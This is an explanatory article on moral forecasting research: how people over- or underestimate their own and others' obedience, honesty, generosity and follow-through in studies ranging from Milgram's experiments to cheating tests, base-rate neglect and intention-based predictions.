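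People who learned the result probably moved even their forecasts for others only part of the way toward it. If 65 percent of people reach the 30th switch, the average can't be below about the 20th, even if everyone else quits at once. But the informed and uninformed halves together put the average person at about the 12th. If the informed half had answered 20, the uninformed half would have had to answer about 4, which is far lower than the Poles' forecasts suggest.

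Laurent Bègue and Kevin Vezirian found the same pattern with a different task in two studies published in 2023, with a total of 1,617 participants. They asked people to imagine an experiment in which volunteers give a fish repeated doses of a substance that will kill it. (In the real experiments, the fish was a robot.) People who knew about obedience research expected others to give more doses than people who didn't know about it. In the first study, this knowledge was unrelated to their predictions about themselves. In the second, those who had it expected to stop earlier than those who didn't.

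Someone who has read about Milgram's experiments might have a good reason not to apply the 65 percent obedience rate to themselves. The psychologist Kenneth Gergen argued in 1973 that learning about a psychological effect can free people from it. If so, that person would be less likely to obey.

Blass found little support for this idea. If Gergen was right, obedience rates should have fallen as more people heard about the experiments. But across studies from 1963 to 1985, the rank correlation between year and obedience rate was .002. Gail Shelton tested the idea more directly in a 1982 dissertation. Shelton had 24 people read a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and answer questions about it, then asked them to act as the experimenter in a similar study and supervise a teacher. As the shocks rose, the teacher, who was an actor, became anxious and angry, complained of stomach pains and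 pleaded to stop. Of the 24 people, 22 kept ordering the teacher on to 450 volts.

Shelton's participants gave orders as well as taking them, and they knew that the learner was acting, so their situation differed somewhat from the one they had read about. But it was similar enough that a person who had absorbed the lesson should have noticed the resemblance. Blass suggests that knowledge may help in a different way. A man who had taken part in a Milgram-type experiment in 1967 wrote to Milgram that the experience had made it easier to recognize and avoid situations ruled by authority than to defy authority once inside one. If that is typical, informed people have some reason to expect to stay out of such experiments, but not to expect to quit at 105 volts if they do take part.

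*Obedience to Authority*, from a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, connects this to psychologist Lee Ross's complaint that Milgram's experiments fail an "empathy test". Most people who have heard the results, even those of all the variations, accept them but still can't imagine giving the high shocks themselves.

### A request to mislead other students

In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange published an experiment with a much milder order and no shock machine. At VU University in Amsterdam, an experimenter told students about a study of sensory deprivation in which participants had panicked and hallucinated, and two had asked to stop. The experimenter wanted to run it again, and asked each student to write a statement persuading friends and fellow students to take part. The student could agree, refuse, or report the experimenter by putting a form in the ethics committee's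 box. The researchers had invented the earlier study to see what the student would do.

Another 138 students read about the situation and chose the response they expected from themselves and from the average student at their university.

| Response | Chose it for themselves | Chose it for the average student | Did it (149 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
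| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The forecasters did expect more of themselves than of other students, especially in reporting the experimenter. But they were badly wrong about both, and most of their error about themselves was an error about students in general. More than three-quarters of students complied, yet fewer than one in five forecasters correctly predicted that the average student would comply.

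Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, describe a similar experiment at the University of Palermo. This time the experimenter told students that he would choose his career over another person's safety. He asked them to write an enthusiastic message for the university newspaper without mentioning the dangers. Only 21 of 100 students refused. Of another 100 who read about the request, 86 said they would refuse. Unlike Milgram's experimenter, this one had no series of replies to wear people down, and he left each student alone for two minutes to think. Long, escalating pressure therefore can't be the whole reason people obey more than they expect to.

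Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest that the question "What would you do in a situation like this?" may have hinted to the forecasters that something was wrong and required a special response. The students in the laboratory got no such hint, and some may have thought they were simply doing the experimenter a favor.

Other versions of the Palermo experiment show that responses to the same request are hard to predict. When two actors posing as students objected aloud and refused to write the message, 76 percent of the real participants also refused. When the experimenter merely mentioned that the previous student had refused, only 26 percent did. To predict these results, a forecaster would have to know that seeing others refuse has a much larger effect than hearing about it.

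People also misjudge what leads someone to speak up. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz on whistleblowing at work. In a survey of 150 people from many professions, participants poorly predicted how much concern for others and loyalty would matter, and they greatly overestimated the importance of features of the organization. Milgram's forecasters are usually said to have made the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to character and too little to circumstances.

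### Harassment and racist remarks

Two well-known studies compare what people expect to do when someone behaves offensively in front of them with what people actually do. The researchers asked people to predict only their own behavior, so the studies measure errors in self-prediction but not how well people would have predicted others.

Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asks sexually harassing questions, such as whether people find them desirable. Most said they would confront him in some way, and 68 percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question. The researchers then put other women through such an interview, which the women believed was for a real research assistant job, and all of them answered every question. The women who imagined the interview mostly expected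 to feel angry, but those who sat through it were more likely to report fear. An applicant who wants the job has something to lose by objecting, and that may be hard to feel when the job is imaginary.

In *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (2009), Kerry Kawakami and colleagues staged a racist incident for students who were not black. Each student waited in a room with two actors, one black and one white. The black actor lightly bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and in some sessions the white actor then made a racist remark. Afterwards the student had to choose one of the actors as a partner for a task. Among students who only read about the incident or watched it on video, 17 percent expected to choose the white actor after a racist remark, but 63 percent of the students who heard the remark in person did so. Those who read about or watched the incident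 also expected to be very upset, while those who heard the remark in person reported little distress.

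## Cheating: when people behave better than they predict

People can also be too pessimistic about their own morals. University of Toronto students predicted they would cheat on a test about five times as often as other students actually did.

Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students 15 easy but tedious sums, such as 45 + 679 + 8 + 11 + 234 + 50 − 71 − 1 − 524 − 25. Anyone who got at least ten right would earn $5. Pressing the space bar made the answer appear, which the researchers told the students was a software glitch. The students thought nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but the researchers counted the presses.

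The 67 students were randomly assigned to three groups. The test-takers did 15 sums and could cheat by revealing the answers. The forecasters saw the same sums one at a time and, instead of solving them, said whether they would reveal each answer. A control group did the sums with no way to cheat.

On average, the test-takers cheated on 0.96 sums (about 6 percent), while the forecasters expected to cheat on 4.82 (about 32 percent). The self-error, which researchers call the moral forecasting error, is therefore 26 percentage points in the pessimistic direction. The difference between the two groups was large, at 0.98 standard deviations, and very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 39 people in the comparison.

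The forecasters' predictions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.32, which was larger than the average. Both figures would be about the same if 45 percent of the forecasters had expected to cheat on about 11 sums and the rest on none. In that case, a large minority expected to cheat often enough to be sure of the $5, and most forecasters were about right.

One of the paper's footnotes contains a mistake. Teper and colleagues write that the difference in cheating was still significant without the students who had no usable body measurements, but the result they print, F(1, 35) = 1.84, p ≥ .05, is not significant. F compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, and for a sample of this size it would have to reach about 4.1 to be significant. The printed result is probably a misprint, because the numbers in parentheses imply that only two of the 39 people were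 left out. Even if both had predicted cheating on all 15 sums, F would have fallen from 10.43 only to about 7.

### The feelings a forecast leaves out

Teper and colleagues think the forecasters went wrong because they didn't feel what the test-takers felt. They draw on the economist George Loewenstein's idea of a hot-cold empathy gap, in which calm people underestimate how much a strong emotion will affect what they do. Researchers have tested this by asking people whether they would later do something embarrassing in public. People were less willing if the researchers had just made them afraid or angry, and more willing after aerobic exercise, which reduces anxiety.

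People usually feel emotions less strongly when they imagine an event than when they experience it. If guilt or nervousness stops people from cheating, those who feel only a little of it while predicting their own behavior will expect to cheat more than they actually would.

To test this, the researchers attached electrodes to the students and recorded them at rest. They then said the recording was over and asked the students to take part in an unrelated experiment, leaving the electrodes on for convenience. In fact, the recording continued. The table shows how three measures changed between the rest period and the first two minutes of the task.

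| Measure | Test-takers | Forecasters | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ejection period (shorter means a stronger heartbeat) | −9.50 ms | −2.40 ms | −2.42 ms |
| Respiratory sinus arrhythmia (how much heart rate varies with breathing) | +0.36 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Skin conductance responses (brief bursts of sweating) | +2.33 | +0.20 | +1.26 |

The two heart measures support the idea that temptation itself had an effect, since the test-takers differed from the control group, who did the same arithmetic. The skin measure doesn't, because the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. *Why we might be more moral than we think* (Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould, 2012), an article for trial lawyers, nonetheless reports that the test-takers sweated significantly more than the control group.

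The 2011 paper also counts all three measures as signs of arousal, which is odd because one of them, a larger rise and fall of heart rate with breathing, usually goes with a calmer body. The researchers expected it to increase because other work had linked it to helpful social behavior, which is a different idea from a pounding heart holding someone back.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups disappears after adjusting for another way they differ. Among the students in this analysis, forecasters predicted 5.59 more instances of cheating than test-takers committed. After adjusting for sweating and the breathing-related heart measure, the difference fell to 1.34. Taken at face value, this result means that the feelings that forecasters lacked explain about three-quarters of the error.

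The size of the part explained by the two measures is very uncertain, though. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 11.89 sums, so the feelings could account for almost none of the difference or for twice the whole difference. Only 43 to 45 students, around 15 per group, remained in the comparisons of body measures. The researchers also dropped heartbeat strength from the analysis after finding that it explained nothing. Of the two measures they kept, only the breathing-related one had a significant effect on its own.

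Even with a larger sample, this analysis would have a problem, because it treats the number of times a test-taker cheated and the number of times a forecaster expected to cheat as the same quantity. The test-takers were doing arithmetic for money and the forecasters were answering questions, so their physical reactions would probably have differed anyway. Because the two groups also had very different cheating scores, almost any such difference could appear to explain the error. A better test would check whether the test-takers with the strongest reactions cheated least. The published correlations can't show this because they mix actual and predicted cheating.

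Later experiments by Teper, Tullett and colleagues (2015), reported in *Errors in Moral Forecasting*, provide better evidence. The researchers found the same error, then tried to change what forecasters believed they were feeling. Forecasters who received false readings suggesting that their bodies were highly aroused made more accurate predictions. In a second study, forecasters who attributed their arousal to something unrelated to the test predicted more cheating. In a third, people who were generally more aware of their emotions predicted less cheating.

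These results suggest that people use their feelings to predict whether they will cheat, but don't show that feelings keep people honest during the test. Someone who learns that their heart is racing at the thought of cheating might conclude that they disapprove of it.

The theory can also explain an error in either direction after the fact, since strong feelings can make people behave better or worse than they expected, as Teper and colleagues acknowledge. The women who sat through the harassing job interview felt more fear than others had imagined, and behaved less bravely. Forecasters also don't always imagine too little emotion. In the experiment with the racist remark, they expected to be much more upset than people who actually heard it said they were.

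In their 2012 article, Teper and colleagues suggest that the size of the reward is one of two factors that could help predict whether people will behave better or worse than they expect. They think students offered $100 instead of $5 would probably have cheated more than they predicted, because excitement about the money might have overpowered their guilt.

The other is whether doing the right thing requires any action. The students could stay honest by not pressing the space bar. If strong emotion makes people freeze, it will keep them honest in a test like this but stop them from rescuing a child from a burning car. This explanation fits many of the cases in which people overestimated themselves, since buying a daffodil, confronting a harasser and defying an experimenter all require action. It doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating takes no more effort than betraying.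 People still overestimated their own cooperation there by 23 points.

### Repeating the test with thousands of people

Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad repeated the cheating test in a registered report, in which a journal reviews the study plan before researchers collect data. In an experiment with 1,839 Canadians, forecasters again predicted much more cheating than other participants committed, by 0.69 standard deviations (Urban, 2024, *Published in JESP*). In another with 1,381 Americans, the difference was 0.72 (Urban, 2024).

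Those effects are smaller than the original 0.98 but still substantial. The participants came from the general population and took part online, so the error can't be limited to students or to people wearing electrodes. In the American experiment, Bø and Sjåstad also tried to correct the error, but their intervention made almost no difference (0.01 standard deviations).

In Canada, the researchers also used a different test of honesty, called a mind game, and the error did not appear. In a typical mind game, participants silently choose a number from one to six, watch a die roll, and earn money if they say they guessed right. Nobody else can know which number they chose, so researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can estimate how many people lied. Out of 600 people, about 100 should guess right by luck. If 250 say they did, about 150 of the 500 who guessed wrong must have lied,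 which is 30 percent.

In Bø and Sjåstad's mind game, the difference between forecasts and behavior was φ = 0.03, where φ is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If the two groups were the same size, they differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. The difference in the Canadian arithmetic test would be about φ = 0.33.

This is a problem for the idea that people are generally too pessimistic about their own honesty because emotion is missing from their predictions. Lying for money in a mind game ought to cause some guilt too, and people imagining it ought to underestimate that guilt. Teper and colleagues could reply that a private lie arouses weaker feelings than pressing a forbidden key, but testing that would require measuring those feelings.

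### Other reasons why the forecasts might be wrong

People may overpredict their own cheating because admitting to imaginary cheating has no consequences. A forecaster who says "I'd press the key" hasn't broken a rule and may even feel honest for saying so, while a test-taker who cheats has to live with it. But claiming to be honest has no consequences either, and in the surveys about charity and voting, people made themselves look better. Politeness toward the researcher can't explain why the forecasts of cheating were too high, because it should have pushed people to predict honesty.

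The forecasters also answered 15 separate questions about cheating, which might have made cheating seem normal or tempted them to vary their answers. But Teper and colleagues had already run a pilot study in which forecasters gave a single number for the whole test. With 127 people, it found almost the same difference, 0.96 standard deviations.

The yes-or-no format of the questions can't explain the error either. Rounding may have raised the daffodil forecasts, but it would have lowered these. If every student had a 6 percent chance of cheating on each sum, and knew it, all of them would have answered no all 15 times.

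A more plausible explanation is that the forecasters overestimated how hard the arithmetic was. A long row of numbers looks unpleasant at a glance, and pressing the space bar seems like the obvious way to avoid adding them. But the sum is quite manageable once someone starts adding (the answer to the example above is 406). The test-takers needed only ten correct answers, so many could probably have earned the $5 honestly. If so, the forecasters' mistake was partly about how much they would need to cheat, rather than about their character. Letting forecasters solve a few sums before predicting would help to test this.

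The mind game fits this explanation because skill doesn't matter in it. A person who guesses wrong can get the money only by lying, and forecasters know this.

The fear of being caught could also explain why the error appeared in one game but not the other. A computer can record a key press, whatever the researchers say, and someone taking the test may worry about that more than someone who is only imagining it. In the mind game, nobody can record the number because it exists only in the player's head. The games also differ in whether honesty means doing nothing, since both liars and honest people have to give an answer in the mind game. Because the games differ in several ways, we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters.

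### When people cheat more than they predict

Some studies of cheating have instead found the usual error, with people overestimating their own honesty. In the take-home quiz experiment, students overestimated their honesty by 30 points, about as much as the Toronto students underestimated theirs.

*Honest Lies* describes an experiment that paid people for accurately predicting a die roll. Participants later reported the roll themselves, and they earned more the better their prediction matched their report. A cheat could have predicted a four with complete confidence and then reported a four, whatever the die showed. Participants mostly made predictions that looked honest, but then cheated when they reported their rolls. Ninety-five percent gave up some money to appear honest.

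If those predictions were sincere, people failed to foresee their own cheating. But they may have known they would cheat and made reasonable-looking predictions to avoid giving themselves away. Paying people for accuracy may not make their forecasts more truthful, because they may accept a smaller payment rather than reveal that they intend to cheat.

### Expecting even worse of others

Bø and Sjåstad also asked participants in both countries about other people, whom they expected to cheat much more than they would themselves. NHH's *About time* (2025), a summary of Bø's doctoral thesis from the Norwegian School of Economics, adds that these forecasts about others were too high.

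In the arithmetic test, people expected to cheat more than they did, but they expected even more cheating from their peers, so they still thought they were more honest than others. Their predictions about their peers were less accurate than their predictions about themselves, which is the reverse of what happened with daffodils and voting.

*Beliefs versus Reality*, by Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Hallgeir Sjåstad, found the same suspicion of others in a larger set of data, 31 comparisons from 11 experiments in which people could lie anonymously for personal gain. Most used a die game in which participants guessed a number in their heads. About 30 percent of participants cheated, and people overestimated the rate of cheating by an average of 13.6 percentage points, according to Dolan (2026) in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*.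 Both liars and honest participants made this mistake.

Most participants (63.5 percent) overestimated cheating by at least five percentage points, but about a quarter underestimated it. A separate group of 285 managers guessed, on average, that 55 percent of people would lie in the die game, which was 25 points too high.

All of those participants lived in the United States. Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues found in *Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly* that people in Turkey, Canada and South Africa also tended to overestimate how many others would lie for money. They were too suspicious of strangers, whereas the people who imagined Milgram's experiment were far too trusting, so a single fixed opinion that other people are good or bad can't explain both errors.

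## Setting aside what people usually do

Epley and Dunning explain the holier-than-thou effect by proposing that people use different evidence to predict their own behavior than to predict other people's. Students predict what other students will do by considering how often students do that sort of thing, which is the base rate. They give little weight to the base rate when predicting their own behavior, and think instead about their own character and plans. Dunning told the Cornell University News Service that we think "the rules don't apply to us" even when we know other people will be selfish.

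### A weighted average

We can write this idea as a formula:

forecast = w × base rate + (1 − w) × impression of the particular case

The weight w ranges from 0, where the forecaster relies only on their impression of the person, to 1, where they rely only on what people usually do. In Epley and Dunning's account, w is high when people predict others and close to zero when they predict themselves.

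The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A school asks parents to give up a Saturday to repaint the classrooms. The parents all know that about 30 percent turned up in past years, and 30 percent turn up this time too. Based only on their good opinion of one another, they would put a typical parent's chance of coming at 60 percent. Based on what they know of themselves, they would each put their own chance at 90 percent.

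| Forecast about | w | Calculation | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical parent | 0.8 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 | 36% | +6 points |
| Oneself | 0.1 | 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 90 | 84% | +54 points |

If the parents also used a weight of 0.8 for themselves, their self-forecast would be 42 percent, only 12 points too high. So most of the self-error in this example comes from the low weight. Its direction doesn't. When the base rate is right, the formula rearranges to:

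error = (1 − w) × (impression − base rate)

The weight parents give to what people usually do determines how much of the error in their impression of themselves carries into their forecast. The impression alone determines whether the forecast is too high or too low. Parents who thought they were lazier than they are would use the same low weight and underestimate how much they would do.

The formula also works only if the forecaster knows the base rate. The psychiatrists who predicted the results of Milgram's experiment may have given full weight to their beliefs about what people usually do, but those beliefs were wrong.

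### Showing people the real donations

The last two experiments in Epley and Dunning's 2000 paper tested this account. Haidt (2006), in *The Faults of Others*, calls one of them their cleverest. A new group of students read about the earlier experiment, in which students could give away part of a $5 fee, and predicted how much they would have given and how much other Cornell students would give on average. Like the earlier forecasters, they expected to be much more generous than the others. The researchers then showed them what real students had given, one gift at a time. The gifts averaged $1.53. When the students were allowed to revise both forecasts, they lowered the one about others but didn't change the one about themselves.

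The self-forecasts didn't change, even though they were probably further from the real gifts to begin with than the peer forecasts were. In the original experiment, self-forecasts were about 90 cents too high and peer forecasts about 30 cents. If the new group started from similar figures, a student who gave the real gifts half the weight when revising would have lowered their self-forecast by about 45 cents and their peer forecast by about 15 cents.

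Some difference between the two revisions is reasonable. The real gifts were practically the answer to the question about other students, but they were only indirect evidence of what each student would give, and they seem to have come from just 13 people. The students may also have felt awkward about backing down. Someone who has just told a researcher that they would give half their fee would look stingy if they lowered the figure, but nobody minds lowering a guess about strangers. This awkwardness can't explain why self-forecasts about Milgram's experiment hardly changed when people learned the result before making any forecast.

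Epley and Dunning conclude from the two experiments that people are unwilling to consult base rates when predicting their own behavior but use them more readily when predicting that of others. They say this explains the difference in accuracy "in part."

People could neglect a base rate because they never look at it, or because they look and decide it doesn't apply to them. Emily Balcetis, who has also worked with Dunning on moral forecasts, tracked people's eye movements toward base rates in a 2009 paper, *How a biased majority claim moral minority*. Eye-tracking can detect only the first kind of neglect. In the donation experiment, the students can't simply have overlooked the gifts, because they used them to revise one of their two forecasts.

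Another possible explanation is that people give base rates less weight whenever they have details to think about, and perhaps they err about themselves because they have the most details there. A forecast about oneself concerns a particular person, unlike a forecast about "other Cornell students on average." People often neglect base rates when they know something vivid about a particular case, even if the case doesn't involve them personally. A car buyer may trust one uncle's complaints over the repair statistics for thousands of cars. Dawes (1999) gives an example from the controversy over recovered memories, in which people took common problems, such as a negative view of one's own body, as signs of forgotten abuse.

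The voting study partly answers this. The peers in that study had details about a particular student, but these details skewed their predictions away from the actual turnout much less than the students' own details skewed theirs. However, the peers had only five facts about the student, far less than students know about themselves.

### When it is right to depart from the base rate

People can be right to ignore the base rate. If all of the school's parents knew for certain what they would do that Saturday, 30 in every 100 would put their chance of coming at 100 percent and the other 70 would put it at zero. All of them would be right, even though each had a w of zero.

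Their forecasts would also average exactly 30 percent. When people have good reasons to depart from the base rate, some go above it and others below, and the differences cancel out. In the voting study they didn't cancel out, so many students must have raised their forecasts too much or lowered them too little.

How far a parent should depart from the base rate depends on how well their reason distinguishes the parents who come from those who don't. Suppose 27 of the 30 parents who come care a lot about the school, but so do 56 of the 70 who stay at home. Of the 83 parents who care, 27 come, or 33 percent, so caring about the school should raise a parent's forecast by only three points. Now suppose 15 of the parents who come also came last year, compared with 3 of those who stay at home. Of these 18 parents, 15 come, or 83 percent. A parent who came last year can therefore mostly ignore the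 base rate, even though caring about the school may feel like a better reason to expect to come.

Psychologists disagree about how reasonable it is to rely so heavily on information about oneself. Windschitl (2008) contrasts two explanations. One is that people habitually focus on information about themselves even when information about others would be just as useful, which has no obvious rational basis. The other is that people know more about themselves than about anyone else, which would be a sensible reason to rely on that knowledge.

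Differences in knowledge can create a gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others, even without vanity. Moore and Small (2007) found that people believe they are above average on easy tasks and below average on difficult ones. For example, someone who knows they got nine out of ten on an easy quiz might cautiously guess that others got seven, but after getting two on a hard quiz, might guess that others got four. Consistent with this explanation, the effect grew when people had accurate information about their own performance and shrank when they had accurate information about other people's.

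This explanation doesn't fit the daffodil sale, though. If the problem were that people know too little about others, the students should have predicted others less accurately than themselves, but their predictions about themselves were much further off. A student thinking about next month's flower sale has only a plan to go by, whereas someone who has finished a quiz may have a score.

### Why nothing corrects the flattering impression

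The low weight people give the base rate explains why they keep a too favorable impression of themselves, but not why they formed it. The impression seems to come largely from trust in their own good intentions. Another question is why people don't correct their predictions about themselves when someone shows them the base rate.

People may set aside what others usually do because they don't like what it implies about themselves. Crockett and colleagues describe an optimistic learning bias, in which people change their beliefs when news is better than they expected but neglect news that is worse. Their participants were predicting unpleasant events, not their own good deeds. If the same bias applies to good deeds, the students in the donation experiment ignored the real gifts because the gifts were small. They might have raised their self-forecasts straight away if the gifts had averaged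 $4. The experiment can't distinguish people who ignore all base rates when predicting their own behavior from people who ignore only the unflattering ones. Repeating it with unusually generous gifts would help.

Some evidence suggests that people resist disappointing news even when it is about them personally. In *An Unlucky Feeling*, Grossman and Owens gave people noisy but unbiased feedback on their quiz scores. The participants decided that their feedback had been unlucky and kept overestimating their scores, though they weren't overconfident about other people's. Since the feedback was about their own performance, the problem may be wider than a neglect of base rates.

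But a dislike of bad news can't fully explain why people mispredict their own behavior either, because people in the cheating test predicted that they would cheat several times as often as they did. Someone protecting a flattering self-image would be unlikely to predict that. Basing their predictions on how often they thought others would cheat wouldn't have helped, since they expected others to cheat even more.

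### Asking what others do

When a prediction about ourselves matters, Dunning advises asking what other people are likely to do in the same situation, or letting someone who knows a little about us make the forecast, instead of spending long imagining what we will do. In *Strangers to ourselves?*, Dunning (2006) also recommends looking at how often we have succeeded in similar situations and accepting the answer even if we don't like it.

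We can estimate how much the advice would help by using people's forecasts about their peers as forecasts about themselves. The average error in self-forecasts would fall from 40 points to 13 in the daffodil study, and from 23 points to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. The advice would help much less for the Amsterdam students who imagined being asked to mislead their friends, who would have underestimated their own compliance by 58 points instead of 73. In the cheating test, it would have made the forecasts worse. Finding out what others did is therefore much safer than guessing.

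Following the advice to the letter would also discard the discrimination in people's own forecasts, which do help distinguish those who will act from those who won't. Epley and Dunning's 2006 paper on self-knowledge is subtitled "Enhanced discrimination but exacerbated bias." A better rule would be to start from the base rate and move away from it only for a reason like that of the parent who came last year.

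Getting people to take the advice is harder. In Dorf on Law's *The Holier Than Thou Effect* (2009), the legal scholar Sherry Colb imagines someone reading that most people predict they would stop to help a person in distress, but most don't. The reader isn't surprised about the others, but is sure that they themselves would stop. Colb argues that the stronger the effect is, the less anyone will believe it applies to them. Colb hopes that a reader who later walks past someone in need will at least notice and remember the study.

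Experience doesn't always correct overconfidence. The bridge players in *Unskilled and optimistic* knew fairly well how good they were compared with others and got accurate results after every session, yet they still overestimated how well they would do. People may also fail to absorb what they learn about others. When Drouvelis and Marx (2022) gave randomly chosen people information about others' donations, many didn't update their beliefs at all. The researchers concluded that this kind of information is unlikely to work unless it is salient and people are engaged.

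People's behavior may be easier to change than their forecasts of it. In *Social Influence in Donation Behavior*, participants made a donation, watched what others gave, and then donated again. They gave more after seeing generous donations and less after seeing stingy ones. The model that best described their second donation combined their first donation with what they had learned to expect from others, much as the formula combines an impression with a base rate. A person who sees others give little therefore has two reasons to lower their self-forecast, because they are probably like the others and seeing small donations will probably make them give less.

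The most encouraging test of the advice was about deadlines rather than good deeds. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students listed when they had finished earlier assignments, and the researchers reminded them that those dates might be relevant to the next one. Their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average. But the students were learning from their own past experience, which is harder to dismiss than other people's.

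Another solution is to correct people's forecasts without asking them to change their minds. According to Dunning, Microsoft added 30 percent to its software developers' estimates of how long a job would take, and 50 percent if the job involved a new operating system. Similarly, if the school's parents put their chances of coming at 84 percent on average, but 30 percent came last year, the school should buy brushes for about 30 percent of them. It should perhaps buy a few spares too, since asking people for a forecast may persuade some of them to come.

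## Trusting intentions and discounting the situation

When people predict their own behavior, they rely heavily on what they intend to do. They can't observe anyone else's intentions, so they predict others' behavior from what those people have done before and from the circumstances. This difference could explain why people's predictions about themselves are flattering, even if they aren't vain. The parents who put their chance of painting the classrooms at 90 percent may sincerely have wanted to come.

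### From "I intend to" to "I will"

The psychologists Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed this account in 2006. As Poon and colleagues later summarized it, people find it hard to judge how likely they are to do something next month, but easy to judge how strongly they intend to. So they start from the intention and adjust too little for whatever might help or hinder them.

Koehler and Poon asked students how strongly they intended to give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later, and how likely they were to do it. The two answers matched closely. Only 20 percent of the students gave blood, and the difference in donation rates between those with strong and weak intentions was smaller than their forecasts implied.

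Another experiment separated wanting to do something from being able to. Students predicted whether they would complete an online survey that opened two weeks later. Some were told that a student researcher desperately needed their help to finish her dissertation, others only that their help would be useful. Some also learned that they would get an email reminder on the day. The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, written by one of the researchers, reports that students who heard the desperate plea gave higher forecasts but were no more likely to complete the survey. The reminder had little influence on the forecasts but a substantial influence on participation.

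The students knew about the reminder when they made their forecasts but didn't think it would matter. Wudarzewski's later thesis, *Great Expectations*, likewise found that participants typically benefited from a reminder but undervalued it when deciding whether to pay for one.

People make the same error when no virtue is involved, not just when they predict moral acts like giving blood, or at least small favors like completing a survey for a stranger. Besides interviewing the hardware-store shoppers, Poon and colleagues telephoned other people about a household project or leisure activity they hadn't started. A University of Waterloo press release, *Students need help to save money, but don't always know it* (2010), describes a study in which Koehler and two other colleagues asked students on a work placement whether they would meet their own savings goal.

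| Act | Self-forecast | Reported doing it | Self-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a home or garden project within 30 days | 92% | 75% | +17 points |
| Finishing a new project or leisure activity within three months | 67% | 31% | +36 points |
| Meeting a savings goal by the end of a work term | 85% | 65% | +20 points |

People gave all of these forecasts as probabilities, so the errors can't come from rounding a slight likelihood up to a yes. People in the telephone survey were also as optimistic about leisure activities, such as a weekend away, as about repairs and cleaning. A wish to seem dutiful doesn't explain the optimism about leisure. Most people plan to be good, so at least part of the error in moral self-forecasts may be ordinary optimism about plans.

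### How much an intention is worth

Intentions partly predict what people will do, but people give them too much weight when making forecasts. The telephone survey lets us estimate how much. Participants rated their intention from 1 to 10. From the published correlations, we can calculate that each extra point of intention raised the average forecast by about 8 percentage points, but raised the share of people who finished by only about 4 points. The table shows the values from straight-line fits to the data.

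| Strength of intention | Self-forecast | Finished | Self-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | +11 points |
| 5 | 44% | 18% | +26 points |
| 10 | 83% | 40% | +43 points |

People therefore gave their intentions nearly twice as much weight as they should have. This explains only part of the error, since even people with the weakest intentions would have been 11 points too optimistic. The top row is the least certain, because few participants rated their intentions that low. The shoppers showed a similar but statistically weaker pattern, perhaps because nearly 80 percent of them gave their intention the maximum rating, which left little variation to study.

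People can fail to act on good intentions because something gets in the way or because their intentions change. The US National Cancer Institute notes that intentions predicted health screening attendance and keeping to a low-fat diet better when they stayed stable over a year. Still, it estimates that intentions leave 70 to 80 percent of the variation in health behavior unexplained.

If people treat "how strongly do you intend to?" and "how likely are you to?" as the same question, we can't learn anything about how they make forecasts from the close match between their answers. Poon and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but they have some evidence against it. Among the shoppers, forecasts correlated .36 with finishing the project, while intentions correlated .22. In the telephone survey, the correlations were .29 and .22, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.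 People seem to have added some useful knowledge to their intentions when they made a forecast.

This account also explains an error that vanity can't. In Sherman's essay experiment, most of the women asked to predict their response expected to refuse, but most of those who hadn't made a forecast agreed to write the essay. If people put too much weight on their intentions, they should overestimate how likely they are to do what they intend and underestimate how likely they are to do what they intend to avoid. The women presumably didn't want to write the essay and didn't anticipate how hard it would be to refuse.

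### Aims for oneself, records for others

In the second half of the account, people use different evidence to predict others than to predict themselves. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. When predicting for themselves, participants thought about their plan for the task and not about how similar tasks had gone. They also explained their past experiences in ways that made those experiences seem irrelevant. For example, someone whose last essay was late because a printer broke might discount that delay because printers seldom break.

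Helzer and Dunning (2012) compared the two kinds of evidence, aims and past performance, in three studies using exam scores and a laboratory task. Students predicted their own scores, and anonymous peers who had a little information about them predicted the students' scores too. The two sets of predictions correlated about equally well with the results, but the peers were less optimistic and so came closer to the actual scores. The students gave more weight to the score they were aiming for, while the peers gave more to past scores. Dunning writes that the students relied too much on their aims and that the peers were right to rely on past scores.

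The peers' good judgment could be a product of the design, since a stranger who knows only someone's last score has little choice but to use it. A friend who had watched the student revise every night might have been as hopeful as the student. But participants also chose which information to exchange. They tended to offer the score they were aiming for when someone else was going to predict their result, but mostly asked for the previous score when predicting someone else's. So they treated hopes as better evidence than past results only when the prediction was about themselves.

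Exam scores aren't moral acts, and they depend on ability as well as effort. But as with charity or voting, people predict their own results from their plans and other people's from past records. The comparison is weakest for acts that people seldom perform, because they have little or no record of their own to ignore.

Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed a broader version of the idea in their 2010 paper *People believe they have more free will than others*. None of their four experiments concerned a moral act. Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010) describes them:

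- Fifty students rated how predictable decisions such as the choice of a major or career were, for themselves or a roommate. They rated their own as less predictable by about one point on a seven-point scale.
- In two experiments, 28 restaurant workers and 50 students thought that more paths were open to them, both good and bad, than to their peers.
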